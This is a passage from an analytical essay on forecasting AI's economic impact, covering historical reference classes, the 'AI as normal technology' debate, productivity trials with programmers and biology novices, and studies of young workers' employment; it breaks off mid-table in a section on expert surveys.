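A forecaster who distrusts the theories can look at what happened in similar cases. Suppose engineers add up the time needed for each tunnel and station on a new metro line and get six years. If the last ten lines in comparable cities took nine years on average, nine is the better starting estimate, because engineers planned those lines the same way and the average reflects how long they actually took. Forecasters call the ten lines a reference class. They start from its average and adjust it only for a good reason, such as ground that is unusually easy to dig.

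Forecasting from similar past cases works for metro lines because there are many of them and most people would choose roughly the same ten for comparison. AI has no such obvious comparison class, and forecasts differ widely depending on which part of the past people compare it with.

### Inventions, millennia and years of research

In *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, published in The Gradient, Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang compare AI with six great inventions: mechanised farming, steam engines, electricity, modern medicine, computers and the internet. They point out that none of these pushed trend growth of GDP per person in the world's leading economy above 3 percent a year. They don't rule out faster growth, but they want strong evidence before expecting it from AI.

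Karnofsky points out in *Forecasting transformative AI* that growth has mostly accelerated over the whole history of the world economy. Output has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history combined. An Open Philanthropy analysis that extrapolates this acceleration projects explosive growth between 2043 and 2065.

Both comparisons include the last 200 years, when growth was fairly steady. Karnofsky thinks this steadiness could be a "blip". A common explanation for the earlier acceleration is that more food supported more people, who had more ideas, which led to more food. That loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. AI that does research could restore the loop, as in the growth models of full automation. But then the forecast for 2043 to 2065 depends on those models as much as on history. The old data are also poor, since nobody recorded world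 output in the year 1000. Karnofsky uses the dates to argue that explosive growth is less outlandish than it sounds, not as a main forecast.

The 3 percent limit has a different weakness, which is that six inventions are very few. A simple rule from probability theory shows how little they can rule out. After N failures in a row, and with no other information:

chance of at least one success in the next m tries = m ÷ (N + m + 1)

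If breaking the 3 percent limit counts as success, then after six failures the seventh invention has a one in eight chance of succeeding. That chance is low, but not negligible for an event this large.

The same rule can be applied to years of AI research. If the effort began in 1956 and had failed for 65 years by 2021, the chance of success by 2036 is 15/81, or 19 percent. But the rule also gives a 50 percent chance of success in 1956 itself, which is absurdly high. Karnofsky summarises an Open Philanthropy report that adapts the rule and gives an 8 percent chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18 percent. He also considers evidence about AI itself, and his own estimate for AI that could automate scientific and technological progress is more than 10 percent by 2036 and about 50 percent by 2060.

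We could also compare this century with all others. If humanity's future is as long as its past, there are between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in total, so the chance that this one matters most is very small before we consider any other evidence. Karnofsky replies that we shouldn't treat this century as randomly chosen, because it is so close to the invention of the computer.

| Comparison | Starting estimate |
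|---|---|
| Six great inventions | Growth per person in the leading economy stays below 3 percent a year |
| The world economy over thousands of years | Explosive growth between 2043 and 2065 |
| Years of AI research since 1956 | 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, 13 percent by 2060, 20 percent by 2100 |
| All past and future centuries | At most a 1 in 1,000 chance that this century is the most important |

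Forecasters cannot tell from the historical record which past case to use as a guide. The choice depends on what caused the result in that case and whether the same cause applies to AI.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most detailed case for comparing AI with electricity and computers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor.

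They separate four stages, which a law firm can illustrate:

- Invention: researchers develop a method, such as the large language model.
- Innovation: a company turns the method into a product, such as a tool that drafts contracts.
- Adoption: a lawyer or a firm decides to use the tool.
- Diffusion: use spreads through the profession, and insurers and courts adapt to it.

Different factors limit the speed of each stage, so a breakthrough in invention may not speed up the later ones. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stress that their forecast doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. They were puzzled that people came around to their view after GPT-5 disappointed, and they think a breakthrough shouldn't lead supporters to abandon it.

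Self-driving cars show how safety risks can slow innovation. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and other games, took only hours to improve by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and collect better data, which improved the software further. But each round put people at risk, so developers could expand only a little at a time. This helps explain the two decades of slow progress that Jones points to.

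Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence on diffusion comes from fields where mistakes do serious harm. They collected about 50 uses of software that makes predictions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a child will suffer abuse. Most of these tools rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Few use more complex machine learning, and Narayanan and Kapoor found none built on transformers, the design behind today's language models.

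They attribute much of this delay to safety, because complex models can fail in ways that testers miss. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is a strong sign of sepsis in old records but of little use on the ward, because by then the doctor has already noticed the problem.

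The 50 tools are good evidence that important decisions can stay with old methods for decades, but weaker evidence about why. If a complex model predicts reoffending barely better than a simple one, a court gains little by switching, even if both are perfectly safe. Language models can do work that the old methods could not, so the incentive to adopt them is stronger. Doctors already use them to transcribe notes. But in an American Medical Association survey cited in Narayanan and Kapoor's guide, the share of doctors who ask a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024.

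### Forty years of electric power

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. The economic historian Paul David showed that electric power had little visible effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years afterwards. At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines, which saved them little. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines. They also had to give workers more freedom and change how they hired and trained them. Finding out what worked took years of experiments in many industries.

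ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so in autumn 2026 generative AI is about as old as central power stations were in 1886. Nobody could have predicted from the productivity statistics of 1886 how much electricity would eventually matter. AI's large gains would appear in the early 2060s if they took as long as electricity's, and in the early 2040s if they took half as long.

Measured by number of users, AI has spread very quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says generative AI reached close to 53 percent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* likewise concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such counts don't measure how much people use it. In August 2024, 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but it was involved in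 only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Trying a free chatbot also takes much less commitment than buying a computer did in the 1980s.

Firms are further behind. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18 percent of US firms used AI in at least one business function around the end of 2025. Of those firms, 57 percent used it in three functions or fewer, and most used it to help with existing tasks. This resembles the period when factories had installed an electric motor but still used belts to drive their machines, although a survey cannot show how long this stage will last for AI.

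The delay may be shorter this time because most offices already have the computers and internet connections that AI requires, whereas electrification needed power stations, cables and motors. But many industries are now more heavily regulated than factories were in 1900, and earlier software has already sped up the office work that was easiest to speed up.

The length of the delay also depends on the starting date. Electricity took about 90 years to raise productivity if we count from 1831, when Michael Faraday built the first electric generator. AI research began in earnest in 1956, so a 40-year delay starting then would have ended in 1996. Counting from ChatGPT treats it as the equivalent of Edison's power station, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from the history of electricity.

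### A substitute for thought

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a post by the blogger oliviahelens, accepts much of this and grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. But slow adoption reflects how institutions work and is weak evidence about the technology itself, so a change can take decades and still be unlike any before it.

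The main objection to comparing AI with electricity is that earlier technologies gave people better tools for carrying out their ideas, whereas AI does some of the thinking. A general substitute for human thought has no precedent. Korinek warns that it could also do the new jobs that displaced workers would move to. If so, even a long record of earlier recoveries would be little help in predicting the next one.

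Chess gives some idea of what could happen when people work with AI. For some years after computers beat the world champion, a person playing with a computer was said to beat the best computer alone. By about 2013, according to oliviahelens, the person had become useless. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the example but think chess is unusual because it rewards fast calculation. They expect that in most work, people using AI will remain as capable as AI alone. oliviahelens replies that predicting the shape of proteins is not a matter of speed, yet people were stuck at about 40 percent accuracy until the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90 percent.

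Software engineering is a better test than chess, because it is a large occupation in which AI already does much of the work. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan says that AI now writes most code, while the number of employed software engineers is still growing. He divides the job into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it, which includes checking the code and taking responsibility for its faults. Each takes about a third of the time. If AI cut the writing time to zero and the rest took as long as before, an engineer could finish at most 1.5 times as many projects.

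Narayanan's interviewer, Yascha Mounk, asked what would stop AI from taking over the deciding and delivering within ten years, perhaps in new companies designed around it. The question is a good one because Narayanan's division describes the job as it is now. The employment figures are evidence against the prediction that automating code would quickly make engineers obsolete, but we can't infer from them what would happen if AI systems also chose the projects and customers accepted software that no person had checked.

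The objection about thought is weaker against the evidence on delays, because delays have several causes. Factory owners needed decades partly because people had to find a better layout by trial and error. Capable AI might shorten that kind of search, but it could not shorten a drug trial in which doctors have to watch patients for two years, and it would not change a law that requires a human signature.

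Novelty is also a weak argument for large effects. *The technology bucket error* argues that technology is not one thing, so "all tech" cannot serve as a reference class. That is fair, but rejecting the class removes a reason to expect slow change without giving a reason to expect fast change. Railways carried people faster than anyone had travelled on land before, yet the economic historian Robert Fogel, whom Ramani and Wang cite, found that they added little to growth because canals and roads already did nearly the same job.

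Fogel's result suggests comparing a new technology with the next best alternative. For AI that alternative is usually a person, so the gain depends on how much cheaper or better than a person AI becomes across the whole economy. Historical data does not show how large that advantage will be. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) describes another way to estimate it, starting from the brain's computing power, the available training data and the cost of telling a system whether it has done a task well. This avoids having to choose a reference class but again requires a theory.

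### How earlier forecasters argued

Forecasters were extrapolating from growth curves long before chatbots existed. Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* begins with the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 used the doubling rate of coal extraction to derive a "Law of Acceleration". He later applied it to human thought and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

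In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge said he was more certain that runaway progress would happen than how it would happen. Ten years later he gave three mechanisms: accelerating technology, machines that design better machines, and competition to get there first. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, accepted that progress in any single technology eventually levels off. But he argued that a faster-improving technology always takes over, so overall progress stays exponential, and he predicted that human and machine intelligence would merge in the mid-2040s.

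Theodore Modis, who supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's best-known book, thought the data showed the middle of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. Early data can hardly settle such a dispute, because exponential growth and an S-curve look almost the same at first. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 32 after five years and 1,024 after ten. An S-curve with the same start and a ceiling of 1,000 reaches 31 after five years and 506 after ten.

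S-curves are no more reliable for prediction, because the forecaster has to guess where growth will stop. In 2005 Modis expected internet use to level off at around 72 percent, but in the United States it has since reached about 92 percent.

Fisher and Severini call people like Kurzweil "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics", and trace the split to three questions that engineering can't settle:

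- Is intelligence possible outside biology? The philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn gave reasons to doubt it.
- How far ahead can anyone predict? Kurzweil draws a curve from the Big Bang onwards, while Acemoglu stops after ten years.
- Do new ideas arrive faster than new obstacles? If they do, progress accelerates, and if they don't, it slows. One study found that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so researchers would have to double their effort in that time just to keep progress constant.

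Fisher and Severini think that transformationalists carry a heavy burden because they need a favourable answer to every question. This seems overstated. A machine that drafts sound contracts changes a law firm whether or not it is truly intelligent. A transformation also doesn't require exponential progress forever, since progress that levels off well above human ability would be enough. Their criticism works better against people who call transformation inevitable than against those who call it likely. They also observe that believing transformation is inevitable can help bring it about, by pushing companies and governments to race.

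Skeptics sometimes use failed forecasts as a reference class. Ramani and Wang cite a review of 31 predictions about self-driving cars since 1960. All 27 that had come due were wrong, but eight were by Elon Musk, so they are far from independent. The forecasters were also wrong about when such cars would arrive, which doesn't show that they were wrong about whether the cars would ever work. On Karnofsky's reading, the familiar story of repeated failed waves of enthusiasm for AI in general is based largely on a single wave. He finds that excessive hopes for human-level machines were mostly confined to 1956 to 1973, and that the enthusiasm of the 1980s was about narrow commercial programs.

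### What the past can limit

History is most useful for predicting changes that need other people's permission. London Underground still employs train drivers, although technology that could do some or all of their work has existed for decades. US air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century. Nuclear power's share of the world's energy has stagnated since the 1990s. Better technology did not remove the obstacles to change in these cases, so anyone who forecasts that AI will transform hospitals, courts or transport within two or three years needs to explain who will change the rules and why they will act so much faster than before.

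The delays seen with past technologies are a weaker guide in businesses that need little permission, because a new company can start without the habits and buildings of established firms. Forecasters should still allow time for the company to earn customers' trust and win business from those firms.

The history of diffusion can help estimate how long AI will take to spread through the economy, but it can't help much in estimating how large the eventual effect will be. Suppose AI eventually makes output per person ten times as large as it would otherwise be, and the change takes 40 years, as with electricity. That would add about 5.9 percentage points to annual growth, exceeding Ramani and Wang's 3 percent limit even with slow diffusion. If AI only doubled output per person over the same period, it would add about 1.7 points.

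Narayanan and Kapoor limit their predictions to the period they describe. They compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for factories but could not have predicted computers. They also admit that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be badly wrong than slightly wrong, especially if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

Past technologies are also a poor guide to particular social effects. Few people foresaw that chatbots would become companions or that some users would develop delusions while talking to them. The widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their guide in 2025. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year forecast of AI's development. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with him about most of what comes next, but they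 call his technical predictions "eerily accurate". His predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he has conceded.

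## Experiments and records from AI in use

Historical comparisons can't settle how large AI's effects will be, so researchers also measure what AI does to work today. The clearest evidence comes from randomised trials, in which chance decides who may use AI. The groups with and without access should then be otherwise alike, so a large difference in their results is probably due to AI. For whole firms and labour markets, researchers mostly have to rely on records of what happened.

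### Experienced programmers and laboratory novices

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR studied 16 programmers who work on large open-source projects, whose code is public. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and for nearly every task a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

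The programmers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24 percent. Economics experts expected a cut of 39 percent, and machine learning experts expected 38 percent. Tasks instead took 19 percent longer with AI, but afterwards the programmers still believed that it had cut their time by 20 percent.

Earlier field studies counted lines of code or finished pieces of work, which AI can increase by making code longer or splitting a job into more parts. Becker and colleagues avoided this by having the programmers define each task before the coin toss. They also examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. Many of these are specific to experts working on mature code, so the result doesn't imply that AI slows other programmers.

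*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. Language models outperform experts on written tests of biology, and governments worry that the models could help amateurs make dangerous viruses. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked through a series of tasks over eight weeks, without anyone teaching them the techniques. All could search the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

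The main measure was whether people completed a core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4 percent with AI and 18.8 percent without. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Other results were somewhat better with AI. For example, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the group without it. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

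The trial is therefore better evidence against a very large effect than for no effect. It also shows that a model's test scores can be a poor guide to how much it helps people in practice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video is better than text at showing how to handle cells. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and beginners may not have known enough to notice.

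### Why trials go out of date

A trial measures the effect of the tools that people used in it. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 between those dates and Opus 4.6 in the month of publication. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers regarded both as large advances in coding. Newer systems built for biology also make fewer errors with DNA sequences. The trial's result remains true of the models from mid-2025, but anyone who applies it to later models has to assume that the improvements don't matter.

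METR's trial appeared much sooner after the experiment, but one participant still found it hard to believe that the newest models would slow developers down. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, this programmer warned that it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later.

METR (2026) began repeating the trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the original programmers and 4 percent less for the new ones. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have slowed the programmers slightly, and METR considers them unreliable for another reason.

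Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part in the trial, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that take two hours either way, and one that takes two hours with AI but 20 without it. AI would cut her total from 38 hours to 20. If she leaves out the long task, the trial will show no saving.

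METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, but the data are very weak evidence of how much larger.

METR is considering several changes to the design, each with a drawback. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI, but would provide less evidence about long-term use. Researchers could set the tasks so that programmers can't hold any back, but these tasks may not resemble real work. Researchers could also assign each programmer to use AI for every task or for none. This would stop programmers from choosing which tasks to submit, but even more of them might refuse to take part, and the results would be less precise.

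Even a perfect trial would miss some of AI's effects. If AI made all programmers faster, software might become cheaper and customers might order more of it. Comparing the two groups in a trial can't reveal this, because both face the same prices and customers. A trial would also miss slow changes. A trial of electric motors in 1890 would have compared factories that all still used shafts and belts, so it wouldn't have measured the gains from redesigning the factory.

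### From written code to finished software

Company records cover far more people and longer periods than trials. But people choose whether and how to use AI, so such evidence usually suffers from selection effects (METR, 2026).

A study by He and colleagues examined a software company where, in June 2025, the chief technology officer set a target of doubling output within a year using AI. The measure was the number of pull requests, proposed code changes that colleagues check before accepting. The monthly average per active programmer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

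AI did not necessarily cause all of this, so he and his colleagues compared each programmer's change after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers in the same months. They estimated that AI raised the number of pull requests to 1.46 times its earlier level. Only about 12 percent came right away, and the rest built up as people used the tools more, so a trial lasting a few weeks would have missed most of the increase.

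The comparison subtracts everything that affected all programmers in a given month. This removes the effects of holidays and pressure from management, but it can also remove effects of AI. For example, if AI reviewers approved everyone's changes faster, programmers who didn't use AI themselves would benefit too, and the comparison would subtract that gain.

Two other statistical methods compare new AI users only with people who haven't started yet. They give increases of just 14 and 18 percent, and the 18 percent increase could be due to chance. He and colleagues think these methods understate the effect by attributing the steep rise in early 2026 to the passage of time. Comparison becomes harder when nearly everyone uses AI, as in METR's second trial.

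More pull requests also don't necessarily mean more useful software. The pull requests became larger on average, so programmers did not reach the target by splitting up their work, and the company did not later reverse a larger share of changes. But the share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with written comments from a person fell from 39 to 21 percent. Faults that take years to cause trouble would not yet appear in the data.

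The company is also unusually favourable to AI, with no limit on what programmers could spend on the tools. Even there, the gain was 44 percent in newer code but only 12 percent in code from before 2022, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. This fits METR's finding of a slowdown in mature projects.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It measured output at several stages, from single lines of code to releases (versions packaged for users). The table gives the paper's estimates for programmers who adopted all three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

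| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A 180 percent increase in commits goes with only a 30 percent increase in releases. An estimate of AI's effect based on lines of code would be more than fifty times as large as one based on releases.

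Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with weak links. People still have to review code, combine it and decide when it is ready, so writing code faster helps less at each later stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy. In the earlier example of an economy with two equal halves, an elasticity of 0.25 would limit the total gain to 26 percent, no matter how productive one half became.

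But this estimate is specific to software, and it comes from the same pattern it is meant to explain. Releases could also have lagged because projects take time to finish, or because much of the extra code was for experiments nobody planned to release. In either case, the true elasticity would be higher.

Demirer and colleagues compared each AI user with a similar programmer from the same week one year earlier. This avoids mistaking people who use AI privately for non-users. Unlike He and colleagues' method, it includes effects that AI had on everyone, but it also includes any other changes between the two years. Demirer and colleagues checked for such changes by applying the same method to coding tools without AI.

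The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 in most of the four marketplaces studied, which include Apple's and Google's app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or customers may need more time to find them. The data also leave out software that organizations write for themselves, such as a hospital's rota system, and AI could be more valuable there.

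### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the most discussed employment study, uses records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month. It divides occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could affect.

From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The same gap was 15 percent in July 2025. The gap comes from reduced hiring, not from more people leaving or losing their jobs.

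Older workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in their sample grew by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. They describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

An employment gap between two groups can give a wrong idea of how many jobs have disappeared. Suppose exposed and unexposed occupations each employ 100 young people. If ten people who would have become programmers become electricians instead, the numbers change to 90 and 110. The gap is then 18 percent, although everyone still has a job. If firms instead worried about AI and hired 10 percent fewer young people for every kind of job, there would be no gap.

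There is some evidence that such shifts don't explain most of the gap. A large inflow of would-be programmers should have made young people's employment in the less exposed occupations grow unusually fast, but it grew at a rate within the range for other age groups. We still can't tell from this how many young people firms would have hired without AI.

The payroll records also can't show effects that take many years to appear. A law firm that stops hiring juniors today may save money at first but have too few experienced lawyers in 2036. AI might be able to do their work by then, in which case the shortage would not matter.

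### Remote work, interest rates and timing

Other changes could have hurt the same young workers. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, which may have led technology firms to cut hiring. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), summarizing research by Emanuel and colleagues and by Lambert and Schindler, notes that remote work spread shortly before generative AI and makes beginners more expensive to train.

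Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing otherwise similar occupations. The table shows how much lower employment growth was for young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

| Other differences taken into account | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points |
| Exposure to interest rates | 17.8 points |
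| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a college education | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap in this test, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. Remote work explains only a little of the gap, and education explains much more. Once all three factors are included, the remaining 8 points could be due to chance.

The result for education is hard to interpret. The job market may have worsened for graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. Or adjusting for education may remove part of AI's own effect, because language models are best at the kind of written knowledge that colleges teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which supports the second reading.

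The timing makes it harder to blame AI for recent graduates' difficulties. The research group Employ America points out that their position had been worsening for years before generative AI. It also cites a US Census Bureau survey in which only 3.7 percent of firms reported using AI in September 2023. So few firms could hardly have caused a large fall in hiring by then, unless they were mostly large employers or other firms cut hiring in anticipation of AI.

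Adoption has since risen to 18 percent of firms, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, although the 2023 survey may have asked a narrower question. Figures for individuals are much higher. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of US workers used AI, and in a 2026 survey cited by He and colleagues, over 70 percent of software developers used it daily. Many workers use AI before their employer reports doing so, and a count of firms gives a shop with three employees the same weight as a bank.

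In a follow-up to the "Canaries" study, the same researchers wrote that AI's effects may have begun as late as 2024, according to ABC News' *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* (2026). The earlier part of the gap would then have other causes. The latest version of the study also reports that exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic, and that the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records.

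Unemployment figures don't clearly show an effect of AI either. The unemployment rate for recent US graduates was 5.6 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to *The Capability Transfer* (2026). The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over the past three years for young people with and without college degrees. Since those without degrees are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI, the institute doubts that AI is the main cause.

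However, an unemployment rate is a poor test of the "Canaries" result, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a café counts as employed. *The Capability Transfer* puts underemployment among recent graduates at 42 percent, so such cases could be common, but that figure alone doesn't show whether AI made them more common.

It seems more direct to compare firms that use AI with firms that don't. The economist Anders Humlum, quoted in NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), points to a study by the companies Ramp and Revelio Labs of more than 21,000 US firms. The firms that spent the most on AI increased their number of entry-level workers by 12 percent in the two years after adopting it.

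This is evidence against the idea that firms buy AI and immediately replace their junior staff. But growing firms tend to buy more of everything, including AI. Adopters can also grow at the expense of other firms. Suppose one translation agency uses AI to win its rival's customers and hires five people, while the rival dismisses fifteen. Comparing the two agencies would make AI look good for employment, even though the industry has lost ten jobs.

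### Which jobs count as exposed

Most of these employment studies depend on a measure of exposure to AI. Slok's comparison showed that such measures give different results for individual occupations, and the "Canaries" study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues shows that the choice of measure can also change a study's conclusion. The study uses both GPT-4's ratings of how much a language model could help with each task and records of people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic divides those conversations into ones where Claude does the task for the user and ones where it helps the user do it.

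| How the study ranks occupations | Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's ratings of tasks | Fell in the most exposed occupations |
| All use of Claude | Fell in the most exposed occupations |
| Use where Claude does the task | Fell in the most exposed occupations |
| Use where Claude helps with the task | No clear pattern, and the top fifth grew among the fastest |

The first two measures, one based on judgement and the other on use, give similar results, which makes the overall finding more credible. But a forecaster who used only the last measure would see no general threat to young workers.

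Brynjolfsson and colleagues regard this pattern as consistent with AI replacing workers where people use it to automate tasks. Interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce it. But the division of occupations reflects how people used Claude at the time. Accountants who ask for help with a tax return in 2025 may hand over the whole return in 2027, which would move their occupation from one category to the other. GPT-4's ratings have a similar problem, because they concern what language models could do and not what later AI systems might do.

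Exposure also depends on how people define an occupation. The title "programmer" can cover both someone who writes small websites and someone who maintains a power station's control software. If AI replaces the first and helps the second, the average for programmers describes neither.

### Can present AI tell us about future AI?

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil argues that most of AI's future economic gains will come from tasks it can't yet do. If he is right, even perfect measurements of today's AI would miss most of its eventual effect.

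He gives several examples of people who relied too much on the AI of their time when judging what AI could do. In 2013 Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs computers could take over, assuming that a programmer would have to write rules for every situation. Language models now do many tasks for which nobody has written such rules. Later, economists described AI as a way to make predictions cheaply, shortly before it began to write essays and draw pictures. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of AI's important abilities that included neither programming nor mathematics.

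Erdil accepts that past trends are often the better guide for tasks that AI can already do to some extent. A series of trials with programmers could therefore help predict AI's effect on programming. For tasks that AI can't do at all, he recommends starting from the human brain, which proves that a certain amount of computation is enough to do them.

He thinks developers already have enough computing power and, for most tasks, enough data to match a person, but lack a learning method as good as the brain's. Evolution found one using at most about 10^45 computing operations, and he estimates that AI developers have so far used between 10^26 and 10^30. He assumes that the amount they will need is equally likely to fall within any power of ten between what they have used and 10^45.

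If they have used 10^30, 15 powers of ten are left. Erdil expects the total to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which would cover three of them, so the chance of finding the method by then is 3/15, or 20 percent. He halves this to 10 percent to allow for errors in the model, but he thinks the true chance of human-level AI is higher because developers could use more computing power to make up for a worse method.

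This kind of reasoning can't be checked without data. The 20 percent figure assumes that every power of ten is equally likely. If the search needed at most 10^36 operations, the chance would be 50 percent, and if it needed at least 10^40, it would be zero. Nobody has observed other searches of this kind that could show which assumption is best.

Frey and Osborne's mistake doesn't clearly favour Erdil's approach either. They reasoned from what they took to be a basic fact about computers, that a programmer has to give them rules. The two trials also show how unreliable such reasoning can be. Experts predicted that AI would make METR's programmers much faster, and forecasters expected it to more than double the success rate in the biology laboratory. Even the programmers who had used the tools misjudged their own speed, and without the trials the experts and forecasters would have had little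 reason to change their minds.

Researchers can test some of Erdil's predictions soon. He expects AI to reach human level in scientific reasoning before perception and movement, because evolution has had far longer to make people efficient at perceiving and moving. Eloundou and colleagues, by contrast, expected language models to have less effect on tasks that require scientific skill. Repeating the biology trial with current models would be a partial test. If the models now gave the right DNA sequences but beginners still failed at the manual work, that would support Erdil's prediction.

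## Expert forecasts and why they do not converge

Researchers can't run trials of AI systems that don't exist yet, but they can ask well-informed people what they expect such systems to do. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 401 members of the public, and 38 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about world politics. The questions took eight hours on average, and the economists and AI experts earned $100 an hour.

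### Growth and work under three scenarios

The participants read descriptions of three levels that AI might reach by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and can shorten years of research to months or days. AI counts as having an ability only if it can do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person. The scenarios do not specify how much firms use AI.

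Economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6 percent chance on average, the moderate one 47.4 percent and the rapid one 14.0 percent. Superforecasters gave 45.0, 42.4 and 12.6 percent, and the public gave 40.8, 41.0 and 18.1 percent. AI experts gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined 62 percent, close to the economists' 61.4 percent.

The table shows each group's median forecasts. Growth is the average yearly rate over the five years before 2030 or 2050. The labour force participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6 percent at the start of 2025.

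| | Growth by 2030 | Same, if AI progress is rapid | Growth by 2050 | Same, if rapid | Participation in 2050 | Same, if rapid |
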